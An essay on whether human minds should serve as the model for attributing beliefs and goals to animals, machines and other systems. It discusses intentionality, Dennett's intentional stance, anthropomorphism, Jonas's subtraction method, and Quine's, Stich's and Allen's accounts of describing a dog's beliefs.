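# Humans as the Model for Attributing Beliefs and Goals to Other Systems

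## What it means to attribute beliefs and goals to a system

People explain one another's behaviour by beliefs, desires and feelings. They might say, for example, that a woman took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology, and almost everyone extends it beyond humans. Dog owners say that the dog thinks dinner is coming, gardeners that the tomatoes want more light, and programmers that the program thinks the file is missing. Some of these remarks are plainly figures of speech, but others may be literally true, and it is hard to say which, or what would settle the question. People usually judge by asking how closely the dog or the program resembles a person. Whether humans should be the standard is still disputed in philosophy, animal research and artificial intelligence.

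### Being about something

Every belief is about something, and every desire is for something. This feature is called intentionality, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* summarizes as "aboutness". The belief that it is raining is about the weather, whereas a puddle is caused by the rain but isn't about it. States that are about something are called intentional states, and they also include hopes, memories and perceptions.

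The philosopher Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874. He held that every mental phenomenon has an object towards which the mind directs itself, and that nothing physical has one. He was puzzled by what kind of relation this could be, since ordinary relations need both parties to exist. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both of them exist, yet a reader can love Anna Karenina, a character in a novel. Brentano at first spoke of the object as lying within the mental act itself. Later, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that it may lie outside the mind, or not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* quotes his appendix of 1911, which says that the thinker must exist but "the object of his thinking need not exist at all". The philosopher Colin Allen (2001) notes in *Intentionality* that nobody can ride a unicorn, but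 anybody can want to. Similarly, mercury rises in a thermometer because of heat that is really there, whereas a person can dread a heatwave that never comes. To credit a system with a belief or a desire is therefore to claim more than that something in its surroundings affects it.

The word "intentional" is easily confused with "done on purpose". Intending to catch a train is one intentional state among many, and most of the others involve no purpose. The belief that it is raining, for example, is intentional because it is about the rain, even though nobody believes it on purpose. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett capitalized "Intentional" in *Intentional Systems* (1971) to keep the two senses apart.

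Consciousness may be a separate matter. A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to burn one's hand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment on blindsight, a condition in which people respond to things they report not seeing. The experimenters showed subjects two drawings of a house, identical except that one house was on fire, with the fire in the affected part of the visual field. Subjects insist that they see no difference, but when asked which house they would rather live in, they pick the one without the fire more often than chance would predict. They seem to have a state about the fire without experiencing it. The philosopher John Searle takes the opposing view that a state counts as mental only if it could at least become conscious. Blindsight hardly refutes him, since the subjects are conscious people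 in every other respect. But it does show that one can ask what a state is about before asking whether it feels like anything, which is useful when studying animals and machines.

### Content and its wording

The content of an intentional state is what a "that" clause expresses, such as "that it is raining" or "that dinner is coming." If one person believes that it is raining and another hopes that it is, their states have the same content.

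The wording of a belief's content can change whether a report of that belief is true. In an example of Allen's, John believes that Margaret Thatcher fell from power, but he doesn't believe that the first female British prime minister fell from power, because he doesn't know that they are the same woman. Either description gives a true report of her fall, but replacing the first with the second makes a true report of John's belief false.

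Describing someone's belief in the wrong words can lead to wrong predictions, even when the words refer to the right person. Lois Lane loves Superman but does not know that he is her colleague Clark Kent. If she hears that Clark Kent is in trouble, she will not conclude that the man she loves is in trouble. Someone who took her to believe that she loves Clark Kent would wrongly predict that she will.

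We can't ask a dog what it believes, as we can with Lois. Allen considers the sentence "Fido believes that a squirrel ran up the tree". An English speaker's concept of a squirrel carries associations that presumably mean nothing to the dog, such as that squirrels are related to rats. Several philosophers, including Dennett, have concluded that human words cannot specify the contents of a dog's mind precisely enough for science. Allen thinks this argument is weak, because a researcher with good data on what dogs can tell apart could describe the dog's belief at length and explicitly rule out the associations that don't apply. That seems right in principle, but the sentence's accuracy then depends on doing that research for each concept. Philosophers also have rival accounts of how to assign content to beliefs, and the dog is a difficulty for all of them.

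### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett offered a way to talk about beliefs and goals without first having a theory of what they are. If you are playing chess against a computer and want to predict its next move, you can use any of three strategies, which he called stances.

To predict a computer's reply from the physical stance, you would use the state of its hardware and the laws of nature to trace the energy from your keystroke through every component until the machine printed its reply. This would work in principle, but in practice there are far too many variables, and people use the physical stance mainly when something has broken. "It won't answer, because it isn't plugged in" is a prediction from the physical stance.

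To predict a machine's behavior from the design stance, you ignore what it is made of, assume that each part does the job its designer gave it, and follow the program through to its output. Nearly everyone predicts machinery this way, for example when they expect a typewriter's bell to ring as the carriage nears the margin. The smallest parts you consider can be transistors, multipliers, or whole strategy-generating routines. The prediction fails if a part malfunctions. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess programs had already become too complicated for even their designers to predict this way.

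The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which you treat the machine as a player. You work out the most rational move given its goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the rules, and its information about the position, and you expect it to make that move. It may also have information about you, such as your weakness for trading knights against bishops. Your prediction can fail even if the machine works as designed, because you also assume that the design is good. If the program has a blind spot in the endgame, reasoning about good chess won't reveal it.

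Dennett (1981) set out the procedure in *True Believers*. One first decides to treat the object as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. Finally, one predicts that it will act to further those goals in the light of those beliefs. An intentional system is anything whose behaviour one can explain and predict in this way, at least some of the time.

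In 1971 Dennett was explicit that the label does not imply that the computer really has beliefs. He allowed that its states could be called "belief-analogues" without changing the calculation. Ten years later he argued, much more boldly, that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to being one. One can accept the advice about chess while rejecting this theory of belief. Dennett admitted that his arguments had won few converts.

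One objection is that the definition would count everything as having beliefs and goals. Dennett raised it himself, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will not move. He answered that this prediction gains us nothing, since we already knew the lectern would stay still and chose its beliefs to fit.

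In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) argues for a stricter rule, that talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unites pieces of behaviour that otherwise have nothing in common. If a water animal waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it meets a trace of a certain chemical, one trigger produces one movement, and adding "it wants food" explains nothing further. Another animal might get food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Its situations are alike only in that in each of them, or in situations much like them, the animal could do something that would bring it food. Here the desire for food and the belief about how to get it capture a pattern that a list of triggers would leave out. Dennett also insists that the success of the stance is an objective fact, so the two views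 are closer than they look. Still, Bennett's condition is more useful because it gives a researcher something definite to look for.

### A thermostat, a worm, a dog and a person

Consider how these ideas apply to four very different systems.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy described a thermostat that switches the heating off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, switches it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed to it exactly three beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. McCarthy conceded that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs or goals to a thermostat to understand it, and he chose the example partly to provoke. He also noted that the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language, not the thermostat's. Dennett made much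 the same point by imagining the mechanism connected to different equipment. It would then regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, because nothing inside it concerns heat in particular. Under Bennett's rule, the thermostat does not qualify as a system with beliefs and goals.

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 nerve cells in its most common form, crawls towards chemicals given off by the bacteria it eats. We could describe it as wanting food and believing that food lies ahead. Dennett was willing to attribute beliefs to animals about this simple. He wrote that a clam that believes there is danger about will keep its shell closed until it is convinced that the danger has passed. This prediction is correct, but we can make it without mentioning beliefs, by saying that a disturbed clam stays shut for a while. Whether there is a stronger case for attributing beliefs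 to the worm depends on how varied its behaviour turns out to be.

The case for attributing beliefs and desires is much stronger for the dog. Dennett observed that if a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, everybody knows which way it will go, without having read any maze experiments. Similarly, one can be confident that the dog will go after the rabbit, round the hedge or under it, without knowing which muscles it will use. As with the squirrel, it remains uncertain how to word the dog's beliefs and desires.

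A person can be as hard to predict as a dog, but people can say what they believe and want, which is a kind of evidence the other three systems do not supply. Someone in a restaurant might ask for a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Dennett doubted that anyone could attribute such a specific desire to a creature unable to declare it. He also warned that because people put their beliefs into sentences, we are tempted to suppose that all beliefs are something like sentences stored in the head, so people may be a poor guide to systems that do not talk.

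McCarthy observed that ascribing mental qualities is most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure is very incompletely known. This is awkward because we hardly need the ascription in the cases where we could easily check it against the mechanism.

### Two opposite errors

Anthropomorphism is the ascription of human characteristics to something that is not human. The psychologist Clive Wynne, who wants to eliminate it from animal research, uses the word more narrowly to mean ascribing human psychological qualities to animals. Other writers include error in the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* quotes a definition by the psychologist Sara Shettleworth on which the attribution usually comes "without sound justification". The neutral sense is preferable because it leaves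 open whether a given attribution is true. In that sense, anthropomorphism is an error only when the animal or machine lacks the characteristic attributed to it.

People readily anthropomorphise. Bruni, Plebe and Perconti call this a natural attitude, which people take towards things whether or not those things are rational agents. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three moving geometrical shapes, and almost every viewer described it in human terms, with shapes chasing and fighting one another. A strong impression that a worm is searching for its dinner is therefore very weak evidence that it is. Dennett thought his own variety of anthropomorphism "conceptually innocent" because it carries over only rationality, perception and action, and no human tastes or hopes. That defence works as long as the ascribed contents are as minimal as he intended,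 but even a belief about a "squirrel" has more content than that.

Anthropocentrism treats human abilities, or the human way of having them, as the measure of whether an ability is real. It tends to make people fail to credit an animal with an ability it has. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this failure "anthropodenial", and the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss called it "anthropectomy".

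Altman (2015) argues that both sides in disputes over animal minds generally start with human-centred concepts from folk psychology, which one side attributes to animals and the other withholds. Suppose a dog sees a squirrel run up a tree. One observer assumes that the dog has the full human concept of a squirrel and credits it with thoughts about rodents that it has never had. Another notices that the dog lacks this concept and concludes that it has no belief at all about what ran up the tree. If Altman is right, demanding more evidence before attributing a belief won't solve the problem by itself, because researchers who do so will make the first kind of mistake less often but the second more often.

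Folk psychology is most secure when applied to people, who can answer questions and correct what others say about them. The human mind is therefore a natural reference case, or human model, from which to interpret other systems. Defenders of this model add that humans are the most complex systems known to have beliefs and goals, and the only undisputed ones. But the thermostat has three states and a switch, the worm has 302 nerve cells, and the dog cannot say what it took the squirrel to be, so we need a reason to apply descriptions that fit a person to these three systems.

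## The argument for starting from humans

The usual reason for describing a dog or a worm in terms that fit a person combines several claims:

1. Human beings have beliefs and goals, and they are the only systems about which nearly everyone agrees on this.
2. We know what it is to have beliefs and goals first of all from our own case.
3. Human beings are the most complex systems we know of that have beliefs and goals, and the most complex case contains whatever the simpler ones have.
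4. When some cases of a thing are doubtful, we should interpret them by the case that is most certain, best known or most complete.
5. So we should interpret other systems on the model of human beings.

The first three premises appeal to certainty, access and complexity. Each could be true without the others, though people often treat them as one. Suppose that visitors from another planet learned to talk with us and had far more complex minds than ours. Everyone would soon agree that they had beliefs and goals, so humans would no longer be the only certain case. If we chose the model by complexity, we would choose the visitors. But we would still have learned what a belief is from our own case, so access would still be a reason to start from humans.

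### Certainty

In *The Human Stain*, Lyon and Keijzer present the appeal to certainty but oppose it, preferring to start from biology. They use "cognition" to mean roughly the processes that let living things come to know the world, and they call any approach that begins with the human case "anthropogenic". Defenders of this approach argue that researchers should start with the case they are certain of and know best. They reason that human cognition is the only example everyone accepts, so its properties are the best guide to a test for cognition in other systems. They can allow that human cognition may turn out to be quite untypical, because their claim is only about where to look first.

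The premise that people agree humans have beliefs is true or nearly true. A few philosophers, notably Paul Churchland, have argued that nobody has beliefs, but their argument covers other animals as well as humans. Doubt about animals alone is much more common. Lyon and Keijzer quote Kennedy, a former professor of animal behaviour, who suggested in 1992 that the mind-body problem would be closer to a solution if scientists stopped assuming that animals have minds.

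We are sure that humans have beliefs, so a theory of belief that implies they have none is probably wrong. But that certainty does not tell us which human features, such as language, hands or a body temperature of about 37 degrees, are necessary for having beliefs. Similarly, someone whose only undisputed example of a metal was iron might conclude that metals are hard, grey and liable to rust. Iron would be a sensible place to start, but they would have to examine other metals, such as copper, gold and mercury, to learn which of its properties belong to metals in general.

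The undisputed case is not always the best one to study, either. Nobody doubts that humans inherit traits from their parents, but Lyon and Keijzer point out that twentieth-century biologists made their great advances in human genetics and development by experimenting on bacteria, yeast, fruit flies and other simple organisms. A defender of starting from humans could answer that biologists already agreed that flies inherit traits, whereas researchers disagree about which animals have beliefs. That is a fair answer, but it means the human case has this advantage only as long as the other cases remain in dispute.

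### Access

The same reconstruction also appeals to access. Lyon and Keijzer treat this as part of the appeal to certainty when they speak of the case "with which we are most familiar". People coined words such as "perception" and "memory" to make sense of their own experience. A researcher who looks for memory in another species can at first recognise it only by its resemblance to human memory. Every human culture appears to have words for thinking, knowing, wanting and feeling, though not all have a word for "mind" or "cognition".

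The phrase "our own case" is unclear here. If it means what each of us finds by looking inward, the argument would make other people doubtful cases, along with dogs, because each person has looked into only their own mind and would have to use that as the model. In *Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, the philosopher Carrie Figdor remarks that people who argue this way mean the human case and "not just me". She adds that to do this is to "ignore the problem of other minds when it suits us".

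If the phrase means the human case as a whole, then we learn about minds largely by watching and talking to others, and it is no longer obvious that only humans can teach us. The philosopher Hans Jonas took this view in a 1969 essay, which Hverven and Netland (2021) quote at length in *Projection or encounter?*. Jonas denied that we get to know minds by inspecting our own, and thought we need dealings with other people to have a mind we can inspect at all. He also thought that creatures recognise one another's states across species, as when an animal detects greed or aggression in another's eyes, posture, sound or smell. Similarly, a child who grows up with a dog may hear that the dog wants to go out as early as she hears that her brother wants a biscuit.

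Jonas was not consistent about this. In an earlier manuscript he wrote that you can find out whether a lizard by the roadside is alive by tickling it with a stalk of grass and seeing whether it moves. A few pages later he wrote that we observe only the lizard's motions, and that we know about sensing and excitement "from within" ourselves. Hverven and Netland think his better view is that we meet life in other creatures first, but they admit the texts are ambiguous.

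Kee (2018), in *Phenomenology and Naturalism in Autopoietic and Radical Enactivism*, suggests a way to combine the two views. We experience another animal as having a mind, without inferring it. When a body is very different from ours, as a bacterium's or a robot's is, we become unsure and may fall back on analogy with ourselves. This plausibly describes what people do, but it also means that we rely most on our own case when the other system is least like us, which is when the analogy is least trustworthy.

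### Complexity

The appeal to complexity is more ambitious, because it would explain why a description that fits humans should fit anything else. Marx gave an early version of it for economics in *The Method of Political Economy*, written in 1857. He argued that bourgeois society is the most developed and complex organisation of production, and therefore supplies the key to earlier ones. Someone who understands ground rent, for example, can understand tributes and tithes. He compared this with biology: "Human anatomy contains a key to the anatomy of the ape." He thought that hints of higher development in lower animals make sense only to someone who already knows the higher form.

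Marx hedged the claim heavily. He wrote that tithes are not the same as rent, that economists who find bourgeois relations in every society "smudge over all historical differences", and that modern categories apply to earlier societies "only with a grain of salt". He added that the latest form of society usually takes a one-sided view of previous ones, seeing them as steps leading up to itself. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky later brought the remark about apes into psychology. According to *The Anatomy of the Ape* (Kellogg, 2017), Vygotsky knew that humans could have developed from apes without apes being fated to become human.

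Jonas made a much larger claim in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). In a passage that Hverven and Netland quote, he suggests that a human being is "the maximum of concrete ontological completeness known to us", and that we may have to determine the other kinds of being by "progressive ontological subtraction". Roughly, the procedure starts with a person, who maintains a body by metabolism, has emotions, perceives, moves about, and makes images and symbols. Removing the images and symbols leaves an animal. Also removing emotion, perception and movement from place to place leaves a plant, and removing metabolism as well leaves only inanimate matter.

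Jonas gave several reasons to think that purpose would survive most of these subtractions. He argued that it certainly exists in people, since anyone who denies it is trying to convince somebody, which is itself a purpose. Humans descend from other organisms, so anyone who holds that purpose began with us has to explain the leap. Every organism must also keep exchanging its matter with its surroundings to go on existing, which Jonas took as a sign that its own existence matters to it. He also imagined a god who knew the world only as a mathematician would. This god could describe all the physics and chemistry of an eye without learning that seeing exists. We know about seeing because we are alive and do it, and Jonas concluded that "life can be known only by life".

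*A Greater Freedom* (2013) connects this downward direction with Jonas's teacher Martin Heidegger, who thought the human being, not the atom, shows most clearly what nature is. According to the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*, Jonas held that purpose does not require consciousness, so his method would attribute to *C. elegans* a striving to go on living but not a small human mind. Subtracting from the human case also has an obvious appeal for the dog, whose belief about the squirrel would be a human belief without the knowledge of zoology.

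### A ladder or a tree

Whether humans are the most complex case depends on how we measure complexity. An African elephant has about three times as many nerve cells as a person, and a mantis shrimp has about a dozen kinds of colour receptor, while most people have three. Humans come first in the range of things they can think about, which is a reasonable measure for a question about beliefs. Even Lyon and Keijzer accept that human cognition is the most complex and sophisticated on the planet.

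But the most complex case need not contain the others. A symphony orchestra is more complex than a bagpipe, but removing players from it will not leave a bagpipe. Hverven and Netland, who defend Jonas on most points, object to subtraction for this reason. An eagle flies with its own wings, and people can get only a vague idea of what that is like from aeroplanes and hang-gliders. Jonas would have to classify the eagle's flight as "locomotion", along with walking and running. Marx gives a similar example from history. Peru, he says, had cooperation and a developed division of labour but no money of any kind, so a highly developed economy can lack something that less developed ones have.

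Jonas could answer that people have the general ability to move about, even if they lack the eagle's form of it. But studying people alone would not show what that general ability is. One would have to compare walkers with swimmers and fliers, treating humans as one case among several. Similarly, Figdor (2022), in *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, observes that a human canine tooth and a narwhal's tusk are versions of the same tooth. The human tooth is not a basic canine with something added, so taking features away from it would not produce the tusk.

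The idea that simpler creatures are incomplete versions of us is far older than Jonas. On the scale of nature, or Great Chain of Being, each species had an unchanging essence, and all species were ranked in a single line by how perfect they were compared with God. The human essence was reason, which Figdor says made human minds unique by definition. If each species has everything the species below it have, plus something more, then we can describe a simpler creature perfectly by subtracting from ourselves. Lyon and Keijzer believe that the chain still influences Western thinking about minds. They think it is no accident that the first scientist to argue that some nonhuman primates have culture was Japanese, since people in cultures influenced by Buddhism see cognition as more evenly spread through nature. One scientist is thin evidence for a claim about whole cultures, but people still commonly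 rank animals as "higher" and "lower".

Evolution branches, so it does not produce such a line. A dog is not an earlier stage of a human, because both descend from a mammal that lived tens of millions of years ago and both lineages have changed since. If we removed everything our line has gained since the split, the result would be closer to that ancestor than to a dog. It would still lack what our line has lost and what the dog's line has gained. The mismatch grows with more distant relatives. Figdor notes that flies and mammals share a gene that plays a key role in eye development, but their eyes do not descend from a common ancestral eye.

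Kinship is also symmetrical, so if it makes human anatomy a key to ape anatomy, it makes ape anatomy a key to ours too. Marx's argument is stronger for economies than for apes, because he believed that bourgeois society had grown out of the ruins of earlier societies and still carried remnants of them, whereas humans did not descend from any ape now living.

Jonas thought that the history of life had a direction. In *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, written to his wife, he described a "hierarchical order of life leading up to human beings". He argued that such a continuous ascent "cannot possibly have gone forth blindly", so matter must have contained the goal from the beginning. Natural selection makes this inference unnecessary, because it can produce more complex creatures in some lines without a goal. In other lines, such as those of many parasites, it has produced simpler ones.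 The history of life looks like a continuous ascent only if one follows just the branch that leads to humans.

His argument from common descent still holds without the ladder. It would be surprising if purpose had appeared all at once with the first humans, so we have some reason to expect goals of a kind in dogs, and perhaps a weaker reason to expect them in worms. The argument gives us no reason to expect them in a thermostat, which shares no ancestry with us. It also doesn't show that a dog's goals are human goals with something missing. Kee keeps what seems defensible in the method by working down from the human case, starting with our closest animal relatives, and describing experience only in sentient creatures.

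### The dispute over anthropomorphism

Cognitive scientists still argue about Jonas because several leading enactivists adopted his account of life in the early 2000s. Enactivism explains the mind through an organism's active dealings with its surroundings. In 2016 the philosophers Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward objected that Jonas's account is anthropomorphic. They argued that he finds concern for survival in his own experience and then attributes it to every organism, down to bacteria, although science excludes unexplained purposes in nature. According to them, Jonas believes that where anthropomorphism and science conflict, "what is wrong is modern science, not anthropomorphism". They advised enactivists to give up the inference from human experience or explain what kind of science would be compatible with it. They recommended building instead on the work of the biologist Humberto Maturana,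 who described living systems without attributing purposes to them.

Hverven and Netland think this misrepresents Jonas. His point was that modern scientists exclude purposes in advance, as a rule of method, and so cannot claim to have discovered that there are none. He also said that we must use the evidence of our own experience critically, to avoid the pitfalls of anthropomorphism. This is a good answer to the charge that he was against science but, as they concede, it does not show that bacteria have purposes. Gahrn-Andersen and Harvey, in *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, add that enactivists try to justify the idea of purposes scientifically rather than simply taking it from Jonas. If the enactivists succeeded, the claim that bacteria have purposes would no longer have to rest on an inference from human experience.

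Other replies concern the word "anthropomorphism" itself. Although De Jesus had earlier accused Jonas of projecting human experience on to other organisms, he argues in *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT* that the word is ambiguous, that Villalobos and Ward are open to the same accusation, and that they need to say why anthropomorphism should conflict with science at all. Gaitsch argues in *Modern Anthropomorphism and Phenomenological Method* that one modern form of anthropomorphism is compatible with today's life sciences. Kee suggests that some of what critics call anthropomorphism relies on a form of life that we share with other animals. For instance, a researcher who ascribes hunger to a dog draws on something that people have because they are animals too.

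De Jesus is right that the word "anthropomorphism" needs care. Jonas is plainly an anthropomorphist in the neutral sense, but bacteria may or may not have the characteristics he ascribes to them. A rule against assuming purposes does not prove that bacteria lack these characteristics, and their ability to keep themselves alive is weak evidence for them. Taguchi, in *Can the Lived Experience of Living Beings Be Approached through Inference?* (2016), concludes that neither Jonas's inference nor the one based on Maturana can settle the question.

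Hverven and Netland themselves raise an objection that seems more damaging than any of this. They say Jonas grants purposes to other organisms only to the degree that they resemble us. This anthropocentrism would be a fault in his method even if every living thing did turn out to have purposes.

### Starting point, standard or meaning

How much the argument could prove depends on what it means to take humans as the model. Humans might be only a starting point, the case we examine first and may later find to be unusual. They might be the standard, so that an animal has beliefs only to the degree that its states resemble human beliefs. Or the reference to humans might be part of what mental words mean, in which case it would be a misuse of language to say that something quite unlike a human sees or thinks, whatever scientists found out about it.

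Figdor uses vision to show that starting from humans need not make them the standard. We understand what vision is from our own case, yet we accept that other animals, such as the mantis shrimp, have real vision, however much it differs from ours. Some features of human vision are exclusively human, but so are some features of the human hand, and nobody infers that other primates have no real hands. Figdor expects the same to hold for abilities such as deciding and remembering, which is a much more controversial claim.

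Researchers who start from humans can still come to treat them as the standard without noticing. Lyon and Keijzer compare the human case to the Gram stain, a violet dye that some bacteria retain and others do not. The dye revolutionised bacteriology, and bacteriologists came to assume that the difference in cell walls it revealed marked a major natural division. The difference turned out to be much less important, since bacteria on both sides exchange genes. Lyon and Keijzer argue that features that stand out in human cognition can similarly come to look like the marks of cognition in general.

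The classic text for the claim about meaning is section 281 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He writes there that we can say only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, that it has sensations, sees, is blind, hears, is deaf, or is conscious or unconscious. He makes much the same point about thinking in section 360. His claim is about how we use these words, which apply first of all to human beings, and is not a report that people had looked for sensations elsewhere and found none. If someone suggested that a stone was in pain, we would not know how to understand the suggestion.

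The remark is less restrictive than it sounds. In section 284 Wittgenstein asks the reader to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations, and then to look at a wriggling fly, for which this is no longer difficult. A fly is not much like a person. The mantis shrimp would qualify too, since it follows its prey with its eyes and strikes at it. Figdor's example therefore does not refute Wittgenstein, although it does count against anyone who would demand a close resemblance. Wittgenstein leaves open how much resemblance is enough, and in what respect, which matters for cases such as a chess computer that plays like a person but does not otherwise behave like one.

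Figdor rejects a stricter claim about meaning, that we have already learned what mental states really are by observing ourselves. People could recognise water long before anyone knew its chemistry, and they adjusted their concept of water to fit the chemistry once they learned it. Our concepts of mental states may be open to the same kind of correction.

Our certainty that humans have beliefs and goals is a reason only to start from humans, since one undisputed case cannot show which of its features matter. Our access to human beliefs and goals supports the same conclusion. It would support a claim about meaning only if the way we learn a word fixed what it can apply to, and the examples of vision and water make this doubtful. It is more plausible that anything with beliefs must behave somewhat like the believers we already know, but a fly could meet that requirement.

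Of the reasons for starting from humans, only complexity would make humans the standard. If a dog were a person with something taken away, it would be reasonable to measure its beliefs by how much of ours remained. But living species are not related that way, so a dog's concept of a squirrel need not be a remnant of ours.

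## How human beliefs are used to describe other minds

A dog chases a squirrel down an alley, loses sight of it, and moments later stands at the foot of an oak, looking up and barking. Most people watching would say that the dog believes the squirrel is in the oak. The dog's concept of a squirrel need not be a simpler version of ours, but we can describe its belief only in our own words. Four American philosophers have explained how such a sentence can describe a mind unlike the speaker's, but they disagree about when it no longer does.

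### Speaking for the dog

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine gave the simplest account of how we use our own minds to describe others. To report what people say without repeating their exact words, we guess their state of mind from their remarks and other signs, imagine ourselves in that state, and say what would then come naturally to us in our own language. Quine called this "an essentially dramatic act" and thought that we report beliefs and wishes in the same way, even those of a mouse, whose state of mind we imagine from its behaviour. Stephen Stich quotes the passage and builds on it in *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter of his book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983).

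When a dog has chased a squirrel and is staring up into an oak, we describe what it believes by imagining ourselves in its place. We would say "The squirrel is up there", so we report that the dog believes the squirrel is up there. Both the state of mind we imagine and the words we use to describe it are human.

Quine admitted that when we imagine ourselves as another creature to describe its beliefs, "we do not generally know how much reality to hold constant". If we imagine being a dog, it is unclear whether to keep our knowledge that squirrels are rodents, or how to allow for a much better sense of smell. He thought a report could be more or less faithful for a given purpose, but there was no strict standard of faithfulness. Our portrayal of a system presumably gets worse as the system becomes less like us, but Quine's account sets no point at which we should stop, so we could attribute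 beliefs this way even to a thermostat.

Quine's account is a believable description of what people do, but it gives them no way to check whether they are right. This would not have troubled him much because, as Dennett notes, he wanted to keep talk of beliefs and desires out of scientific theory.

### Resemblance to the speaker's belief

Stich turned Quine's performance into a claim that can be true or false. Suppose a woman says, "The dog believes that the squirrel is in the oak." According to him, she does the following:

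1. She claims that the dog has a belief, meaning an internal state that arises from perception or inference and combines with desires to produce behaviour.
2. She speaks the words "the squirrel is in the oak" as an actor speaks a line, without asserting them. The word "that" points to this small performance.
3. Her line picks out a possible state of her own, the one that would normally cause her to say those words if she meant them.
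4. She claims that the dog's state is similar to that one.

The claim is about similarity because beliefs can fade by degrees. Stich describes Mrs T, who once knew that President McKinley was assassinated but is gradually losing her memory. In the end she still remembers that one sentence but has forgotten almost everything connected with it. Her belief becomes less and less like ours, and there is no moment at which she stops believing that McKinley was assassinated.

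How much similarity we require before attributing a belief depends on why we are asking. In one imagined case, experimenters show Mrs T her husband, apparently suffering electric shocks. They tell her that a red button will stop the shocks if McKinley was assassinated, and a green one will if he wasn't. She rushes to the red button. It is hard to deny that she does so because she believes McKinley was assassinated, even though her memory is no better than before.

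Stich names three main kinds of resemblance, and does not claim that the list is complete:

- **Causal pattern.** Two beliefs are alike if they have similar links to perception, to other mental states and to behaviour. The dog's state came from chasing a squirrel and keeps the dog at the oak, much as ours might.
- **Surrounding beliefs**, which he calls ideological similarity. Here the dog is very unlike us, since it has no views about rodents and little grasp of the difference between living and non-living things.
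- **Reference.** Two people's beliefs are alike in this way if the words they would use refer to the same things. The dog has no words, but the history of its concept may still link it to a particular object or kind of thing.

For Stich, saying that a dog believes something compares its state of mind with ours, and the context determines which similarities matter. If a neighbour asks why the dog is barking at the oak and not at the elm, the causal pattern matters most, and it is true that the dog believes the squirrel is in the oak. If a sceptic asks whether the dog would have chased a squirrel-shaped machine with the right smell just as eagerly, and whether it even knows that squirrels are animals, the surrounding beliefs matter, and the same sentence is false. Stich sees no contradiction in this, just as the Soviet Union was more like Canada than like Cuba in a conversation about climate,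 and more like Cuba in one about politics.

This answer to the question about the dog is convincing because it explains why sensible people have answered it both ways. It also makes the speaker's own mind the standard for describing the dog's, so a speaker who thought differently from us might truthfully say things about the dog that we could not, and might find our beliefs hard to describe.

Using ourselves as the measure of other minds can fail even between people. The anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard reported that the Nuer, an East African people, believe that a cucumber used in certain rituals is an ox. Few English speakers can imagine sincerely saying this while sane, so they may at first suspect that the Nuer do not think rationally. Stich observes that this suspicion often weakens as they learn how the belief fits into the rest of Nuer life. In such cases, anthropologists sometimes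 use the people's own term for a belief instead of an English equivalent, and explain at length how the belief relates to other beliefs and to what people do.

The less a believer resembles the speaker, the fewer of the speaker's sentences are close enough to report the believer's beliefs. Stich doesn't conclude that such a believer has no beliefs. People could come to differ from us to any degree by changing one belief at a time, and our descendants may well do so. It would be absurd to say that they had stopped believing things because we lacked the sentences to report their beliefs.

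### Cancelling what the dog does not know

The word "squirrel" may suggest too much when used to describe what a dog believes. Replying to Stich and Dennett, Allen proposes that researchers could find out which of those suggestions to cancel. He would test what dogs can tell apart and also study what their senses and nervous systems can respond to.

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, argues against the philosopher David Armstrong's proposal that generations of animal psychologists might eventually discover the exact content of a dog's beliefs. Stich's example is Fido, a dog who loves bones. Fido ignores very small and very large bones, and a plastic one coated in flavoured soy protein would fool him. Suppose psychologists had a complete list of the shapes, surfaces and molecules that make Fido treat something as a bone. We still couldn't say that he believes there is a bone in front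 of him, because his concept also covers fakes. It would be even worse to say that he believes there is an object with those shapes and molecules in front of him, because he knows no chemistry. So even the complete list would not give us a sentence that states his belief.

The same difficulty arises with the dog at the oak. Stich later invented the word "furrel" for everything that a dog treats as a squirrel, including lookalikes. If the dog has chased a lookalike up the tree, folk psychology gives us no way to decide whether it wrongly believes that a squirrel is there or rightly believes that a furrel is there.

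Allen can avoid the dilemma about the list, because he does not need to claim that the list is in the dog's mind. We could say that the dog believes there is a squirrel in the oak, meaning something with a certain look, smell and way of moving that it can chase, and that it has no opinion on whether the thing is a rodent. This does not credit the dog with any knowledge of chemistry or zoology. The description is long, and no short English sentence would express the dog's belief, but Stich accepts long explanations of this kind for the Nuer. Dogs have no words for us to borrow, but a researcher could explain "furrel" just as an anthropologist explains a Nuer word.

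Allen therefore has the stronger argument about whether we can describe the dog's belief, although Stich is right that no ordinary sentence will suit every conversation.

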